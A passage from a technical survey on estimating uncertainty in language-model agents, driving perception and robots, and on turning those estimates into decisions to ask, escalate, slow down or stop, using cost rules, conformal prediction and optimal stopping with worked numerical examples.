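| Agreement, semantic entropy | Text only | Several more runs | Misses consistent errors |
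| Probe | Internal activations | Almost none after training | Untested transfer from answers to actions |

Ensembles, the standard tool for estimating epistemic uncertainty in perception, are harder to use with language models. A deployed language model is a single network, so the disagreement term D in the ensemble formula is always zero. The formula would therefore count all uncertainty as aleatoric, even where the model lacks knowledge. Training five copies of a large model is impractical, so researchers approximate an ensemble by training several small sets of additional weights for one model.

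### What an agent can be wrong about

A detector answers the same question on every frame: which objects from a fixed list are in view, and where they are. An agent's question comes from a user, and the agent can misinterpret it. In the database example, the model could assign a probability close to 1 to its deletion command being valid and still choose the wrong customer. Oh and colleagues point out that estimators designed for question answering measure the uncertainty of the answer given the question, and that only a few also measure the ambiguity of the question.

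Lin and colleagues match different sources of uncertainty to different remedies. If a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask the user a question, and if it lacks knowledge, it should search. When a tool is unreliable, the agent can repeat the query or consult another source. If an earlier step introduced an error, the agent needs to revise its plan or undo some of its work. Agents that work together add another source of uncertainty, because agents built on the same model can agree on the same mistake. A single uncertainty score does not identify which remedy a case needs.

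Errors in tool results are particularly hard to notice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) write in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* that most methods help an agent decide whether to call a tool but neglect the possibility that the tool's output is wrong. Suppose the customer database uses an outdated search index that returns only one of the two records. The deletion now looks unambiguous, and every signal in the table above may indicate high confidence. Mao describes how an agent can also cause this problem itself, when a confident wrong action produces a misleading result that raises the agent's apparent certainty at the next step.

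A plan can be wrong even if each action in it is sensible. Lin and colleagues cite work in which models rated plans as highly feasible although the models lacked the information needed to carry them out. Agents that operate a computer through screenshots can also misread the screen. They can misidentify a button, or identify it correctly and be wrong to click it, and a record of whether the task succeeded does not distinguish the two errors.

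High uncertainty can also be harmless. If an agent can check the account's status either before or after its billing history, a model that splits its probability evenly between the two actions has high entropy, even though either order works. Oh and colleagues call this solution multiplicity and list it as an open problem, because entropy can be just as high when the model does not know what to do. This is less of a problem for a detector, since an object in front of a car usually has one correct class.

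Repeated sampling is also harder for an agent than for a driving detector. A detector can run again on the next frame, and running five networks on one image does not affect the road. Sampling an agent's next command five times is equally harmless if the harness does not execute the commands. But comparing the samples requires a rule for deciding when two commands are equivalent. Two differently worded database queries may return the same records, while two deletion commands that differ by one digit may affect different customers. Models that compare the meanings of sentences were not built to compare commands. Sampling entire runs is often impossible, because repeating a run that sends an email or deletes a file changes the environment. Computation is also a constraint, since five samples at each of 50 steps require 250 generations, even before their meanings are compared.

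### From one step to fifty

In the earlier example, each of fifty independent steps succeeded with probability 0.98. At 0.99 per step, the chance that all fifty succeed is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

If each step has a 99% chance of success, independent of the others, an agent has about a 90% chance of completing 10 steps without a failure and about a 37% chance of completing 100. To reach 95% over 50 steps, each step would need a success probability of about 99.9%.

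This calculation assumes that errors are independent. Lin and colleagues show with a coin how much that matters. Suppose an agent has two steps, and both succeed if the same coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 for each step is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead needs tails, the task never succeeds, although the step confidences and their product are unchanged. For any two steps with success probabilities p_1 and p_2 and correlation ρ, the probability that both succeed is

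p_1 p_2 + ρ √(p_1(1 − p_1)) √(p_2(1 − p_2))

So even perfectly calibrated step confidences do not determine the confidence for the task.

Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks with a built-in expert planner. They counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen the planner's remaining route to the goal. For an agent based on the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the individual steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no wrong steps after 20 steps, and 14% after 50. The actual shares were 62% and 27%. The predictions were too low because they treated errors as independent, whereas errors cluster in the same runs.

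Overconfidence has the opposite effect. In a separate test with chains of four unrelated questions, a model's confidence in each answer had a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.20, and multiplying the four confidences increased the error to between 0.36 and 0.53. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence contributed about ten times as much to the total error as the correlation did.

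Multiplying the per-step chances of success also assumes that the agent cannot repair an error. Suppose an agent checks its work after each step and repairs four out of five errors. The chance of an unrepaired error falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and the chance of success over 50 steps rises from 61% to about 90%.

An agent can also remove uncertainty before it makes an error. In the database example, the model assigns 0.55 to one record and 0.45 to the other, which is an entropy of 0.99 bits. A clear answer from the employee reduces this almost to zero. But a running product of step confidences would keep the factor of 0.55 for the rest of the task, and later steps could only lower the product. A gate that used this product might keep triggering long after the employee had resolved the doubt.

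An agent may repair an error but run out of steps before finishing the task. The ALFWorld agents had 50 steps per task. After a first error, the expert's remaining plan returned to its earlier length in about 60% of runs, which means the agents had undone the damage. Yet only 10% of Qwen3.5-9B's runs with an error succeeded, and 8% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent on recovery.

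### Oh and colleagues' formulation and measurements

Oh and colleagues put these sources of uncertainty into one formula, which builds on their chain of actions, observations and environment states. An observation is whatever the agent receives after an action, such as a tool result or a reply from the user. With entropy or negative log-likelihood as the measure, the total uncertainty of a run with T turns is

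U_run = U_start + Σ_t (a_t + o_t)

U_start covers the ambiguity of the task and of the user's first request. The sum runs from turn 1 to turn T. For each turn, a_t is the uncertainty in the agent's choice of action, given what has happened so far, and o_t is the unpredictability of the response to that action. Earlier methods are special cases. Question answering has one turn, and its estimators usually keep only the action term. Methods for multi-step reasoning also leave out the observation term, and they add up the action terms, average them or take the largest.

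No term in the formula is negative, so an additional turn can never lower the total, even if it consists of a useful question. The term that a question adds can only be offset if the answer makes later terms smaller. A careful agent that asks three questions could therefore have a higher total than a careless agent that asks none. This conflicts with the aim that successful runs should have lower uncertainty on average. Oh and colleagues conclude that an estimator should treat actions differently by type, because gathering information reduces uncertainty, while changing the environment increases commitment and risk.

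The observation terms are hard to estimate because the agent's model does not produce the observations. Oh and colleagues tried using the agent's model to estimate the probability of the user's messages on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents help users, simulated by a second language model, in areas such as retail and telecommunications. The agent's model assigned very different probabilities to the messages than the model that wrote them, so its probabilities were a poor measure of how predictable the user was.

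They also tested how well three common signals predict whether an agent will complete its task. They averaged the NLL, the token entropy and the stated confidence over each run. The last three columns give the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance:

| Model and domain | Success rate | NLL | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
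| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The best result, 0.685, is only slightly below the 0.704 that Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor achieved for missed road users, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. Most of the other results are close to chance. The correlation between the signals and success was statistically significant only for GPT-4.1 in the telecom domain. The telecom figures for Kimi-K2.5 are less informative because the agent hardly ever failed. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) excludes telecom from its own tests of failure prediction for that reason.

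Averaging may explain part of the weak performance. If an agent has a confidence of 0.99 at 29 steps and 0.55 at the step where it deletes a record, its average confidence is still 0.975. Tracking how uncertainty changed during a run did not help either. In the telecom domain, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones, so a gate that relaxed as uncertainty fell would have relaxed more in the failed runs.

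### Stated confidence against a step counter

Unlike Oh and colleagues, Lin and colleagues included a baseline that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken so far, fitted to the outcomes of other runs. At every step, the agent also wrote down its confidence in the current action and its estimate of the probability that the whole task would succeed. This gave two further estimators, that probability and the running product of the step confidences.

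One task was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence. The agent could search for articles and had at most six steps. The other was ALFWorld, with its limit of 50 steps. The last three columns again show the AUROC, here for predicting success from the information available at each step:

| Task and model | Runs | Success rate | Stated probability | Product of step confidences | Step count |
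|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 300 | 66% | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 512 | 51% | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 416 | 32% | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, the product ranked runs best, scoring 0.07 above the step count. This advantage remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the stated probability's smaller advantage did not. On ALFWorld, the step count beat the stated probability by 0.22 for Qwen3.5-9B and by 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's stated probability ranked runs worse than chance, so a gate that used it would have favoured the runs that were going to fail.

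The step count predicts failure on ALFWorld because successful runs end early and failing ones continue towards the limit. The easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. The product of the step confidences probably benefits from this too, because it shrinks with every step whose confidence is below 1 and so partly counts steps. Lin and colleagues warn that an estimator can look predictive just because it tracks the length of a run. They recommend comparing every estimator with a baseline that uses the number of steps so far but not the final length, which is unavailable during a run.

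They repeated the HotpotQA test with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 72% of the questions correctly and needed only 2.7 steps on average. Because the runs varied so little in length, the step count performed no better than chance, and both of the model's own signals were clearly better. But its stated probabilities were less well calibrated than the smaller model's, with an error of 0.248 compared with 0.125.

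The stated probability was too high late in the run for all four combinations of task and model. With Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, it was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. With Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld, it was 30 points too high in the first ten steps and 83 points too high in the last ten. Most runs that last this long fail, and the stated probability did not fall enough to reflect this. An average over all steps can hide the problem because early underconfidence offsets late overconfidence.

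Lin and colleagues then used the recorded outcomes to recalibrate the stated probabilities. For Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the calibration error to less than 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.498. The correction turned the signal into an almost constant forecast, like the score of 0.70 for every prediction in the earlier example. Recalibrating with labelled runs can correct the level of a score, but it cannot add a ranking the score lacks.

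Stated confidence in individual actions also failed to reveal many errors. In ALFWorld runs with at least one wrong step, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B, with an average stated confidence of 0.86, and about a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B, with an average of 0.84. A gate with a threshold of 0.8 would have let many of these actions through while the agent still had most of its steps left to recover.

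The study tested only small models on the long task and used the stronger model only on the short one. It did not test probes or semantic entropy, so it does not show whether they would beat a step counter.

### Signals from the whole run

A step count describes a run's progress only crudely, and several methods use more detailed measures. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) also found that the probability of the text and stated confidence are poor predictors of failure in long tasks. At the most anomalous step of each failed run, the average score was 0.981 for repetition and 0.883 for stagnation, so the agent was largely repeating itself without making progress. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which Lin and colleagues describe, extracts many such features and uses a simple model to convert them into a probability of success. Its developers tested it on eight benchmarks.

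Other methods keep a separate uncertainty estimate for each step but combine the estimates differently. SAUP gives each step a learned weight that depends on the situation, so doubt about a deletion can count for more than doubt about a search. UProp separates the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps and estimates both by sampling alternative paths.

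Mao proposes lowering the agent's confidence when a tool returns something unexpected. Before each call, the software uses the model's token probabilities to predict the kind of result, such as success or an error. If γ is the probability that the model gave to the kind of result that actually occurred, the confidence at step t is

c_t = δ × r_t + (1 − δ) × c_(t−1) × γ

Here r_t is the confidence computed from the current step alone, and δ sets its weight. For example, suppose δ is 0.4 and the confidence is 0.9 for both the current and the previous step. If the tool returns a result to which the model gave a probability of 0.9, the new confidence is 0.85. If it returns an error to which the model gave a probability of 0.05, the new confidence is 0.39.

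Mao has not yet tested this rule on agents. Estimators for individual steps are generally hard to train and evaluate, because only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed assess every turn. The rule would also miss the outdated index in the database example, because one plausible record is the kind of search result the model would predict.

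## How an estimate becomes a decision to fall back

Whether a gate should trigger a fallback depends on the uncertainty estimate, the harm an error would cause, and the drawbacks of falling back. A 5% chance of error may be acceptable when an agent sorts photographs, but it is far too high when the agent deletes customer records.

### Weighing an error against a fallback

C. K. Chow derived the basic rule in 1970 for recognition systems that could refuse to classify an input. Let e be the probability that the current output is wrong. If the system continues, its expected cost is e × C_error, where C_error is the cost of one error. If it falls back, it pays C_fallback in every case. Falling back is cheaper when

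e > C_fallback / C_error

Suppose a wrong deletion takes 100 minutes to repair and a question takes an employee 2 minutes to answer. The database agent should then delete without asking only if its probability of error is at most 2/100, or 2%. It gives its preferred record a probability of 0.55, so its probability of error is 45%. Deleting that record would create 45 minutes of repair work on average, compared with 2 minutes for the question, so the agent should ask.

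*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes and sets the penalty for a rejection, c, as a fraction of the penalty for an error. If c is 0.2, the system should choose a class only when that class's probability is above 0.8. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so a poorly calibrated score is good enough for the gate as long as it falls on the right side of the threshold.

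An error in the estimate does damage when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the agent reports a 1% chance of error when the true chance is 10%. It continues, and the company spends an average of 10 minutes on repairs that a 2-minute question would have prevented. If the agent instead reports 10% when the true chance is 1%, it asks a 2-minute question to avoid an average loss of 1 minute. With these figures, underconfidence can waste at most 2 minutes per decision, while overconfidence can waste up to 98.

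Chow assumed that the probabilities were known exactly. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found his rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors. They proposed several thresholds, related to the classes in the data. An agent's designer could similarly set one threshold for deletions and another for searches, and check each against recorded outcomes.

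The costs can vary too. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost of a rejection as c(x), a function of the input x. A question that takes 2 minutes during office hours may hold up a task until morning if the agent asks it at night. The fallback can also fail. If the employee picks the wrong record 5% of the time, the average cost of a question is 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7 minutes, and the threshold rises from 2% to 7%. A stopped car also carries some risk, which belongs in C_fallback.

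### False alarms when danger is rare

Suppose a car's perception becomes dangerously degraded in one of every 1,000 hours of driving. A monitor checks once an hour. It detects 95% of the dangerous hours and raises a false alarm in 1% of the safe ones. Over 1,000 hours, it causes an average of 0.95 needed stops and 999 × 0.01 ≈ 10 needless ones. The probability that an alarm is correct is

P(danger | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.087

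So the monitor causes about ten needless stops for each needed one, even though it sounds accurate. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this ratio, but lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would bring it close to one to one.

About ten needless stops for each necessary one may still be reasonable. Under Chow's rule, a car should stop at an alarm that is right 8.7% of the time if ignoring a real danger is more than about 11.5 times as bad as stopping. A serious crash is easily that much worse. But stopping in a live lane can also cause a crash, and each stop may occupy a remote assistant whose time is limited.

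A monitor in a car that checks ten frames per second makes 36,000 checks an hour. With a false alarm rate of 1% per frame, it would raise 360 false alarms an hour, and the car would be unusable if the gate acted on all of them.

### Persistence, hysteresis and graded responses

A *persistence check* makes the gate wait until an alarm has appeared in several consecutive frames. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, which is about one false stop every 28 hours. The chance of detecting a danger would fall from 95% with one frame to 0.95³, or 86%, with its first three frames. However, false alarms are rarely independent. A reflection that triggers one in the first frame will probably trigger another in the next, so the real improvement is smaller. The check also delays the response by 0.2 seconds, the time between the first and third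 frames, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres in that time.

*Hysteresis* uses two thresholds to keep a system from switching back and forth. For example, a car might slow down when its estimated risk exceeds 5% and return to normal speed only when the risk falls below 2%. If the estimate fluctuated between 4.8% and 5.2%, the car would slow down once, whereas a single threshold of 5% would make it switch repeatedly. *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023) uses a similar pair of thresholds to describe how human drivers merge. A simulated driver makes a new plan when the perceived collision risk exceeds the upper threshold. The driver also makes a new plan when the risk is below the lower threshold and a set time has passed since the last update, because otherwise nothing would prompt the driver to drop a cautious plan once the conflict was over.

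A *graded* gate has a mild fallback as well as a severe one. Chow's reasoning extends to this case. Suppose a crash costs 1,000 units. Slowing down costs 1 unit and prevents 80% of crashes, while stopping costs 20 units and prevents all of them. If p is the probability of a crash at normal speed, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1,000p | below 0.125% |
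| Slow down | 1 + 200p | between 0.125% and 9.5% |
| Stop | 20 | above 9.5% |

Without the option to slow down, the car would have to stop whenever p exceeded 2%. Having that option lets it react to much weaker evidence and stop less often.

Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal, in *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*, tested a graded design for automated lane keeping on motorways. The vehicle receives hazard reports by radio from other vehicles or roadside equipment, and they can be wrong. A report alone can only put the vehicle into a "cautious state", in which it slows gently and avoids unnecessary lateral manoeuvres. The vehicle's own sensors must confirm the hazard before a handover, a minimal-risk manoeuvre or emergency braking. If they find no hazard at the reported place, the vehicle returns to normal speed.

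The report has to arrive early enough for the vehicle to slow down before its sensors could detect the hazard. Slowing from speed v to speed v_c at a deceleration a takes a distance of

(v² − v_c²) / (2a)

Slowing from 90 to 60 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about 87 metres. If the sensors detect obstacles at 75 metres, the vehicle has to begin slowing about 162 metres before the hazard to be at 60 km/h when the sensors can detect it.

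Hasan and colleagues simulated a stationary obstacle in the vehicle's lane, with ten runs for each condition. In the third condition, the obstacle was 50 metres closer than reported:

| Condition | Speed at detection | Time to collision | Average braking required |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 86.5 km/h | 3.1 s | 3.3 m/s² |
| Accurate report | 59.6 km/h | 4.5 s | 1.3 m/s² |
| Inaccurate report | 71.5 km/h | 3.7 s | 2.0 m/s² |

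Even an inaccurate report helped because the vehicle was already slowing when its sensors detected the obstacle. The simulation did not include false alarms. Hasan and colleagues argue that these would be harmless because the vehicle brakes only gently, but they did not include other traffic that might have to react. Because the trigger was a message from outside the vehicle, the results support the graded response but not any particular estimate of perception uncertainty.

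A response can also vary continuously. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the safety envelope, the space a vehicle must keep free around itself. The method builds on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for calculating safe distances, and makes the envelope large enough that the probability of needing a larger one stays below a risk threshold. Suppose the gap a car needs is normally distributed around 30 metres because the speed of the car ahead is uncertain. With a standard deviation of 4 metres and a risk threshold of 1%, the car keeps a gap of 39 metres. If the standard deviation doubles, the gap grows to 49 metres. In a simulated motorway merge, designers could trade safety against performance by changing the risk threshold.

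The same choice between a hard and a graded gate arises inside the planner. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps a running probability for each possible state of the world, such as a traffic light being red. One version discards camera readings whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, while another keeps every reading but gives uncertain ones less weight. Schäfers and colleagues found that accounting for uncertainty made decisions more robust when the images were corrupted.

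### Uncertainty that would change the plan

Chow's rule assumes that an error matters and that the fallback can prevent it. These assumptions can both fail even when uncertainty is high. Suppose an ambiguous shape behind a fence has a 55% chance of being a pedestrian, and another in the car's lane has a 5% chance. The entropy is 0.99 bits for the first and 0.29 bits for the second, so a gate based on entropy would react to the shape behind the fence instead of the one the car might hit.

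The alternative is to calculate the value of resolving the uncertainty, which is the expected loss under the best plan now minus the expected loss after resolving it. When the shape is behind the fence, the car's plan is the same either way, so the value is zero. When the shape is in the lane, suppose the car has to slow down until the shape is identified, which delays it by 5 seconds. If the shape were already identified, the car would continue without delay 95% of the time and stop for 20 seconds 5% of the time, an average delay of 1 second. Resolving the uncertainty is therefore worth 4 seconds.

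*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) applies this idea to safety manoeuvres. When a monitor detects a perception failure, the software constructs a plausible alternative scene and compares the risk of the car's current plan in the perceived scene and in the alternative. A small failure that makes the plan dangerous therefore counts as higher risk than a gross failure that does not affect the plan's safety.

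Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, use a similar calculation to decide when a car should consult a large vision-language model in the cloud. The software samples plausible positions for the detected obstacles and plans a route for each sample. If J_base is the cost of the plan for a cautious reading of the scene and J_i is the cost for sample i, the *expected planning gain* is the average of

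(J_base − J_i) / J_base

The car calls the cloud model only if this gain, minus penalties for the call and the delay, exceeds a threshold and the answer is expected before the car reaches the obstacle. The cloud model can suggest a path but never steers the car, which keeps its local plan if the answer arrives late or would make the plan infeasible.

In a simulation on a 110-metre route with two clusters of unfamiliar objects, the car called the cloud twice and finished in 22.4 seconds. A car that called every 5 seconds made four calls and took 24.1 seconds, and a car without the cloud took 25.9 seconds. With moving obstacles, Chen and colleagues report a success rate more than 6% higher than with calls at fixed intervals. These comparisons show that selective calls can beat a timer, but they leave open whether planning gain is a better trigger than the size of the uncertainty, because no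 car used the size of the uncertainty alone. The samples also move only obstacles that the car has detected, so the calculation misses any that the detector overlooked.

Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, tested the size of the uncertainty directly. In their benchmark, the fallback is to run the same detector again at a higher image resolution. A controller then decides whether to keep speed, slow down or brake hard. They counted the second run as useful if it reduced the controller's loss, which penalises late braking, needless braking and changes of command.

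On 3,376 frames from nuScenes, the closer look changed the loss in 273 cases and made the decision worse in 40% of those. Across all the datasets and controllers tested, the share made worse ranged from 34% to 62%. In one frame, the sharper image revealed a bus that the detector had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software placed it inside, and the car braked hard. Requiring detections to persist for three frames changed these shares by at most 6.8 percentage points.

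Selecting frames by the detector's uncertainty was no better than selecting them at random in any of the main test settings. A selector with perfect knowledge of the outcomes would have removed 31% of the braking loss on a larger set of 850 scenes while examining at most a fifth of the frames closely. Examining every frame closely had no reliable benefit. Models trained to predict how a closer look would affect the decision recovered part of the possible gain for braking, but most lost their advantage once Cong and Luong counted the time the models needed.

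These results concern single decisions by simple controllers. When Cong and Luong let 70 simulated drives continue for 8 seconds, the effect on safety was in the predicted direction in 57% of them, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The benchmark is strong evidence against using the size of an uncertainty as the only trigger, but it does not establish that a gate based on single decisions makes a whole drive safer.

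### Conformal prediction

Chow's rule needs a probability of error that is accurate near the threshold. *Conformal prediction* works even if the scores are badly calibrated. It uses past cases with known answers to turn the scores into a set of options that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it to decide when a robot controlled by a language model should ask a person. For example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

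The language model writes four possible actions, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then has to choose one, and the software reads the probability it gives to each letter. This avoids the problem that longer texts have lower probabilities, because a single token represents each option.

Before using the robot, the designers collect N situations and label the correct option in each. For every situation they compute a *nonconformity score*, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. They then sort the scores from lowest to highest. If the permitted failure rate is ε, the cutoff is the score at position

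(N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

With N = 400 and ε = 0.15, this is position 341. Suppose the score there is 0.92. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and the other options 0.05 or less, two options remain and the robot asks. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out.

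The guarantee is that

P(the correct option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε

The proof relies on *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the situations carries no information. The new situation's nonconformity score is therefore equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401 scores, and the chance that it is one of the lowest 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%. Ren and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that all situations are independent draws from the same distribution.

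This probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so the cutoff from any one set may miss the target. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter cutoff, set so that 99% of calibration sets meet the target. Labelling 400 examples took them about 1.5 hours for single decisions and 4 hours for tasks with several steps.

The proof does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. If they are poor, the sets become larger and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the share of tasks in which the robot needed help rose from 67% to 86%. *LBAP* (2024), a follow-up, also accounts for whether an action is feasible, so that the model's confidence better matches task success. With a better match, the robot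 can reach the same target with fewer questions.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on two physical robots, one working in a kitchen and one sorting toy food on a table. They compared it with a simpler method that adds options until their uncalibrated probabilities reach a chosen total, which they tuned to give the same share of correct plans in simulation:

| Task and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help requested |
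|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, conformal | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | none |
| Sorting, conformal | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | none |

The plans met their targets of 85% for the kitchen and 75% for sorting. The rate of completed tasks in the kitchen fell below its target because the guarantee does not cover dropped objects or mistakes in perception. The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly. The sorting robot asked for help at least once in 92% of its trials, although the tasks were ambiguous by design.

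The guarantee also applies to all decisions together, not separately to those the robot makes alone, which limits its value for a gate. In the kitchen, 13% of the plans were wrong, and the robot acted without help in 33% of the tasks. If all the wrong plans had been in those tasks, about 39% of the robot's unassisted decisions would have been wrong, and the guarantee would still have held.

### When the calibration data no longer fit

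A distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose 90% of the instructions in a robot's calibration data are clear and 10% are ambiguous. The prediction set misses the correct option in 10% of the clear cases and 60% of the ambiguous ones, so the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 15%. If half the instructions in a new household are ambiguous, the miss rate rises to 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 35%, and coverage falls from 85% to 65%. The cutoff stays the same, and the method does not detect the change.

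Ren and colleagues did not measure this loss, since they designed their tests around the same kinds of situations as the calibration data. Chen and colleagues' car illustrates how a threshold can degrade, although its threshold is not conformal. They used five kinds of object that the detector had not seen in training to choose a confidence threshold of 0.8 for recognising unfamiliar objects. The detector flagged 71% of those objects, but only 61% in a test on six other kinds.

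The most direct fix is to collect new calibration data. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could do this in its user's home, with the user saying what each instruction meant. If the designers know how the mix of situations has changed, they can instead reweight the old data, a method Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. In the example, each ambiguous case would count 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each clear one 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times when the cutoff is calculated. Reweighting can't help with situations missing from the old data.

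Gibbs and Candès proposed another repair in 2021, which adjusts the method during use. After each decision, the software updates the failure rate ε_t that it uses to set the cutoff:

ε_(t+1) = ε_t + η(ε − m_t)

ε is the target miss rate, η is a small step size, and m_t is 1 if the last set missed the correct option and 0 otherwise. A miss makes the next sets larger, and a run of successes gradually makes them smaller. The long-run miss rate approaches ε even under a shift. However, the software has to find out the correct answer after each decision. The rule also permits a series of misses before the sets have grown enough, which may be acceptable for sorting toy food but not for avoiding pedestrians.

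A task with several steps violates the assumption even within the same household, because each action affects the situations that follow. Ren and colleagues solve this by calibrating on whole tasks. They score each task by the lowest probability the model gave a correct action at any step, and use the resulting cutoff at every step. The target then applies to the whole task, and the method need not assume that errors at different steps are independent. They used this version for the sorting robot. New tasks still have to resemble those in the calibration data.

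### When to stop and escalate

All the gates so far compare acting now with falling back now. An agent can also continue for a while and decide later, when it has more evidence. Mathematicians call choosing when to decide an *optimal stopping* problem. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies it to a small language model that, while writing its answer, can pass the question to a larger one.

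After each token, software updates B_t, the estimated probability that the small model's finished answer will be correct. It does not use token entropy directly as this probability. Instead, it learns from labelled examples how patterns in such signals relate to success. Let q be the probability that the larger model answers correctly, γ the cost of escalating, L the cost of a wrong answer, and κ the cost of each further token. If the only alternative to escalating now is to finish the answer, the small model should escalate at token t of T when

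B_t < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

At the last token, the final term is zero. If the expert is always right (q = 1), a question takes 2 minutes and an error loses 100 minutes, the rule is then to escalate when B_t is below 98%. This is the same as Chow's threshold of a 2% chance of error.

This formula escalates too early because it ignores what the next token might reveal. Suppose q is 0.9, γ is 0.15, L is 1 and κ is 0.002. Escalating costs 0.15 plus a 0.1 chance of an error, or 0.25 in total. The current belief is 0.6, so finishing the answer would cost about 0.4. But suppose the next token will raise the belief to 0.9 with probability 0.6, or lower it to 0.15 with probability 0.4. The small model could then finish in the good case, at a cost of about 0.1, and escalate in the bad case. Waiting for that token would cost

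0.002 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.162

This is less than the 0.25 for escalating at once. The optimal policy accounts for such possibilities at every token. Software computes it backwards from the last token, where only two choices remain. Shaikh proves that, if the signals are independent given whether the answer will be correct, the optimal policy is always a threshold on B_t, though the threshold can change from token to token.

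Shaikh first tested the rule in a simulation with these costs and answers of 40 tokens. The costs in the table cover computation and escalation but not wrong answers:

| Policy | Correct answers | Cost per question | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% |
| Large model only | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
| Formula without the value of waiting | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

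The formula that ignores the value of waiting started with a threshold of 0.828, above the initial belief of 0.60, and escalated 62% of the questions at the first token. The optimal threshold stayed below 0.1 until the end, then jumped to 0.75. But a constant threshold tuned on the simulation reached 95.8% at the same cost, so most of the benefit came from accumulating evidence and little from changing the threshold over time. Shaikh notes that the advantage over the large model is partly an artefact, because the simulated large model is equally reliable on easy and hard questions.

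Calibration mattered more than the schedule. Shaikh proves that, with the simple threshold formula, the extra cost of using a wrong belief is at most L times the average gap between the estimated and the true B_t. In the simulation, Shaikh made 30% of the questions that the small model would get wrong look like successes. The small model then answered more of these questions itself, so the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37% and accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. This problem can occur even when the expected calibration error is low.

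Shaikh's test on real models used two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and 257 short programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%. The estimated belief had an AUROC of 0.51 at the start of an answer, which is close to chance, and 0.76 at the end. Escalating earlier saves more computation but relies on weaker evidence.

With a threshold of 0.5, the small model escalated 37% of the tasks to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through its answer. Together, the two models solved 74.7% of the tasks and generated slightly fewer tokens in total than the small model alone, because the small model abandoned many answers early. Letting it finish each answer before deciding whether to escalate gave about the same accuracy but took 1.41 times as many tokens as the small model alone. These token counts overstate the saving in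 computation, because each token from the larger model takes several times as much computation as one from the small model.

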